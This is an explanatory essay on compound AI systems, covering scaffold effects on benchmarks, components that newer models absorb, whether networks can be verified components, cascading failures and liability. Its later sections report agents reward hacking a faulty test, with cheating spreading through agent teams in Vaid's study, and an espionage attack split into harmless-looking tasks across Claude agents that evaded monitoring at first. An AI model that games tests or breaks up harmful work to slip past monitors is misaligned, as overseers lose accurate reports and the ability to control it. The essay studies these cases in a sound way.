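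Marcus and Davis listed seven things that general intelligence needs. These include an explicit model of the world that keeps track of facts, such as what is in a house, as well as reusable knowledge and common sense about time, space and causes. They expected large pretrained networks to remain useful, but wanted to combine them with reasoning and stored knowledge. Some of their evidence is out of date. They wrote that such models had no natural way to use a database, and so could not convert rupees into kroner as Apple's Siri did. Products now do this by letting the model call a search tool, but this partly supports Marcus and Davis, because the exchange rate still comes from outside the network.

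The computer scientist Yann LeCun has similar complaints about language models but wants a different architecture. His 2022 proposal includes a learned model of the world that predicts the results of possible actions before the system chooses one. On this view, adding components around a language model is not enough.

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, made the case on engineering grounds. According to the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), their post introduced the term "compound AI system". Zaharia and colleagues give four reasons for building one:

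- Extra engineering can bring more improvement than extra training. In their invented example, tripling the training budget raises a model's success in programming contests from 30% to 35%, while generating many programs and testing each one raises it to 80%.
- A model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, and a system can add current or private data.
- Developers can control a system more tightly, for example by filtering its output or checking facts.
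- Applications need different balances of cost and quality. Code suggestions have to be cheap, but a client might pay several dollars for a correct legal opinion.

These reasons hold whether or not the failures are architectural. Suppose a company trains a model on all its files, including the payroll. Any employee might then get a colleague's salary out of it, because everyone uses the same parameters. A system can instead search only the files that the person asking has permission to open. This would be a good design even if the model never made a mistake.

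Chen, Ye and Wang call hallucination, outdated knowledge and limited reasoning "structural limitations". They attribute these to pretraining on fixed text and to predicting one token at a time, but the choice of training text is not part of the architecture. Their case for compound systems would be just as strong if they did not call the limitations structural.

The engineering case depends only on a weaker form of the second premise, that adding a part is currently cheaper or quicker than changing the model. The strong form is doubtful for fabrication, since Wei and colleagues cut a small model's errors by two thirds by changing its reward. Whether the weaker form is true may depend on the task, and can change with a new model.

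### How much the surrounding software adds

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns a model into an agent. It selects the model's input, carries out the actions the model proposes, stores intermediate results and may check whether the task is finished. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for the same models in different scaffolds.

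A model can score far higher in a scaffold than on its own. On WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites such as online shops and forums, GPT-4o completed 13.1% of the tasks on its own and 54.6% in a scaffold called WebOperator. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B went from 5.6% to 48.5% in another scaffold, which put it ahead of GPT-4o in a plainer one (31.4%). These comparisons are not controlled, because the systems also differ in how often they retry and some may use further training, so the scaffold may not account for all of the improvement.

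The model matters at least as much as the scaffold around it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents that work through a computer's command line. In one scaffold, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the score from 35.2% to 64.7%. Keeping GPT-5.3-Codex and changing the scaffold raised the score further, to 78.4%.

*ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds around GPT-4o on 300 programming issues. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, 184 were solved by at least one scaffold, and only 52 were solved by all five. The paper attributes the best scaffold's failure on the other 37 solved issues to the software, since the same model solved them with a different scaffold. That probably overstates the software's effect, because a model's output varies from run to run. Five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues between them than one run, and the count alone doesn't show how much of the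 difference is due to chance.

A scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on the CORE-Bench Hard test and 0.15 on the OnlineMind2Web test, although the lower estimate is very uncertain and could be as high as 0.58. The paper recommends using several scaffolds to compare models. Someone choosing a product should test the exact combination of model and scaffold they plan to use.

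### Parts that a better model makes unnecessary

The components around a model, its scaffold, may be needed only until a newer model can do their work itself. Lu and colleagues call this the "moving boundary" problem, because responsibilities shift from the components to the model. A model may even take over only part of what a component does. If Lu and colleagues are right, the choice of scaffold should matter less for stronger models.

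Coding results support this argument. In SWE-bench Verified, a system must fix 500 real faults in Python software, and hidden tests are used to check whether each fix works. The table uses Guo and colleagues' figures to compare mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of roughly 100 lines of code, with two scaffolds that give the model more tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | SWE-agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
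| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | – | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | – | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 77.6% | – |

The simple scaffold was more than 10 points behind with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than one point behind with Opus 4.5. Part of the narrowing may come from the settings, since the 76.8% run used extended reasoning and the same model and scaffold scored 74.4% with a medium amount.

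Results on command-line tasks do not show this convergence. For the 20 models with Terminal-Bench results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than any in the table, scored from 58.0% to 76.4%. These are public leaderboard entries from many teams, so prompts and budgets differ as well as scaffolds.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the prediction in a more controlled, preregistered experiment. GAIA's questions are meant for a general assistant and may require web searches, calculations or reading files. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In the second scaffold, it writes a plan and then carries it out. In the third, the work is divided among a planner, an actor and a rater. The table shows the gap in accuracy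 between each model's best and worst scaffold, excluding runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's interface.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Stronger Claude models depended less on the scaffold for the easier questions, as Starace had predicted. But on the harder questions, the strongest model had the largest gap between scaffolds, scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

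The 28-point gap reflects differences in tools as well as in how the scaffolds organise the work, since ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor. It falls to 14 points if the runs affected by the interface fault count as wrong answers. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning off, which may have made them rely more on outside planning.

These results are compatible if a scaffold helps most with tasks at the edge of what a model can do. An engineer at Anthropic described this pattern in March 2026, after building a harness in which Claude wrote whole applications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early when it seemed to be running out of context window, so an earlier harness periodically cleared the window and started a new agent with written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the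 work into short stages.

The planner and the evaluator stayed in the harness. Without the planner, the model built applications with fewer features. The evaluator, which clicked through the finished application looking for faults, still helped with tasks that the model could not do reliably alone, but on easier tasks it only added cost. In one comparison using Opus 4.5, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls. This is one example, and the person who designed the harness judged the results.

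CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, a policy report from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests that absorption is useful for forecasting, because inventions in compound systems can be early signs of what leading models will later do by themselves.

Some parts will remain outside the model however good models become. Training cannot supply a price list that changes tomorrow, and rules about which files an employee may open, or logs that an outsider can trust, would lose their value if the model could alter them. A permission check should therefore stay even if the model has never tried to open the wrong file. Developers can train a model to plan and correct itself, however, so they can reasonably test at each release whether they still need a separate planner.

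Lu and colleagues recommend dividing the surrounding software into small components, each with one responsibility, so that developers can remove a component when a model takes over its work. They acknowledge that adding components increases the communication between them and makes the system harder to understand.

### Whether a neural network can be a component

In ordinary engineering, a component comes with a contract that states what the user must supply and what the component will then do. A sorting program, for instance, takes a list of numbers and returns the same numbers in order. Once someone has verified it, thousands of programmers can use it without reading its code.

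In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Eerke Boiten, a professor of cyber security at De Montfort University in Leicester, concludes that neural networks "cannot be developed, or reused, as components". Boiten spent 20 years on methods for proving that software meets its specification. These methods depend on compositionality, which means engineers can understand a system from what its parts do and how they fit together. Boiten argues that a neural network's internal structure does not correspond to its functions in any useful way, so nobody can verify it piece by piece.

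That leaves testing the whole network, which Boiten considers hopelessly inadequate. There are too many possible inputs to try them all. If the network can give different answers to the same question, one correct answer doesn't show that it will usually be right. Retraining to fix one fault may introduce others.

Part of the answer comes from statistics. A tester can draw questions at random from those the system will actually receive. If n independent tests produce no failure, then with 95% confidence

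failure rate < 3/n, approximately.

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. This limit does not depend on the number of possible inputs, just as a polling company does not need a larger sample for a larger country. The method also works when outputs vary randomly, because repeated testing measures how often the answer is right.

This kind of guarantee has weaknesses. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The guarantee also covers only questions like those in the sample, and an attacker will choose unusual ones. If the provider changes the model, as seems to have happened with one of the reference checkers Kim and colleagues tested, the testing has to start again.

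Engineers can also restrict what the model can do. Suppose a hotel's assistant handles refunds. The developer lets the model fill in a form with a booking number and an amount, but doesn't give it access to the bank account. An ordinary program rejects the form unless the booking belongs to the customer, the amount is no more than the price paid, and the hotel has not already refunded the booking. Whatever the model writes, the hotel cannot refund more than the customer paid. Engineers can verify the program with the methods Boiten trusts, without understanding the network.

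The contract in this example limits the damage but does not guarantee a correct decision. The model might still give a refund to a customer who is not entitled to one. A checker can also guarantee correctness for some tasks, such as writing formal proofs, but not for most, and Boiten's objection still has force there. Boiten does accept networks as components of larger systems in limited roles where other parts can reliably detect and manage their errors. The hotel's assistant partly fits that description.

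Boiten's objection also raises the question of whether improving one part improves the whole. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, found that it often does. In one artificial task, a system had to find a table entry by its number and solve the small sum in it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found the right entries but made mistakes in the sums, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse. Using Claude to find the entries and Gemini to solve the sums got everything right. Across several systems, choosing a model for each step improved accuracy by 5% to 70% over using a single model throughout.

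Boiten considers this kind of reuse impossible, yet it works without any knowledge of the networks' internals. But the method assumes that improving one part never makes another worse, which Chen, Davis and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

### How faults pass from one part to another

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe how a system can fail even when each part does something reasonable. In their imagined example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a company's mental health chatbot after a stressful day. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a service from another company classifies all this as a crisis. The chatbot's model then receives a crisis plan and writes a reply to match, and the system files a formal report.

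Testing each part separately could miss this failure. The database returned accurate messages, the model followed the plan it received, and the classifier may have made a defensible judgement based on its input. The problem came from the combination, and nobody had tested what the classifier does with messages that the database selects. Neumann and Singh offer a framework and examples rather than an experiment, so their paper doesn't show how common such failures are.

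A real case from 2025 has the same structure. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. The group split its attack into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring did not catch this at first because the harm came from how the tasks fitted together. Anderson concludes more generally that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has.

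### A cheat that spread through teams

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how one bad result affects the agents that see it. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid told them not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the faulty test and returned the answer it expected.

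Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file. The file showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, automatically labelled as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

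These agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For instance, some problems may be easier to cheat on. In another experiment, Vaid set the number of accepted cheats in the file directly. The table shows how many agents then cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
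| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% for luna is far above its 7% when working alone, probably because the team instructions also explained that programs are accepted by passing the visible tests. When Vaid told single agents the same thing and gave them no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 cheated. So part of the jump from 7% to 94% comes from the instructions, but seeing a cheat also had a large effect.

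When the automatic check passed one cheat, it made every agent that read the file more likely to cheat. The usual arithmetic for checkers misses this effect because it assumes that the model's chance of a right answer stays the same whatever the checker accepts.

A stricter checker only partly solved the problem. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows an agent how to pass the faulty test. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, and 20% of agents cheated. When the file marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

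Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours without labels. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. But in a separate experiment, agents moved straight on to a new problem in the same conversation, and 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

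Results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because Hu, Ghahremani and co-authors found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary work.

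The results show that combining parts can make a system less reliable than the model alone. A buyer who tested gpt-5.6-luna by itself would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and had no warning of how a team would behave. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has also passed hidden tests. Removing rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, but nobody has tested that.

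### Who answers for a fault

Splitting a product into parts often means splitting it among companies. Suppose a letting agency's chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline for an appeal. One company supplied the model, another supplied the search service, and a software firm connected them and wrote the instructions. The search may have returned an old version of the law, the model may have misread the current one, or the firm's instruction to answer in one sentence may have led the model to omit an exception.

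A system of this kind should be easier to inspect than a single network, because its parts exchange text that people can read. Lu and colleagues recommend recording the inputs and outputs of every part, including outside tools. With those records, an investigator could tell whether an error came from a bad search or from misreading the results. But Neumann and Singh point out that each company typically sees and controls only its own part, so perhaps no one can see the whole chain. The records may be held in three places under separate contracts. Tracing the chain is harder still when an agent chooses its own tools, because the suppliers can differ from one question to the next.

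Even complete records may not identify one company at fault. In the mental health example, every supplier could show that its part had worked as described. Only the party that chose the combination could have prevented the failure. The Shanghai court in the AlienChat case reasoned similarly when it blamed the developers who had added components to the model, not the model itself.

One workable rule would make the company whose name is on the product answer to the user, and leave it to recover the cost from its suppliers. The tenant would then know where to complain, and the agency would have a reason to test the whole chatbot before offering it. But a small letting agency cannot examine a large company's model or stop it from changing, and the supplier's contract may exclude any compensation.

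For the same reason, regulation of the system must also cover the model. Thousands of products may use one model. If the model has a fault that only its developer can see or repair, testing each product separately would cost far more than imposing one duty on the developer, and might still miss the fault.
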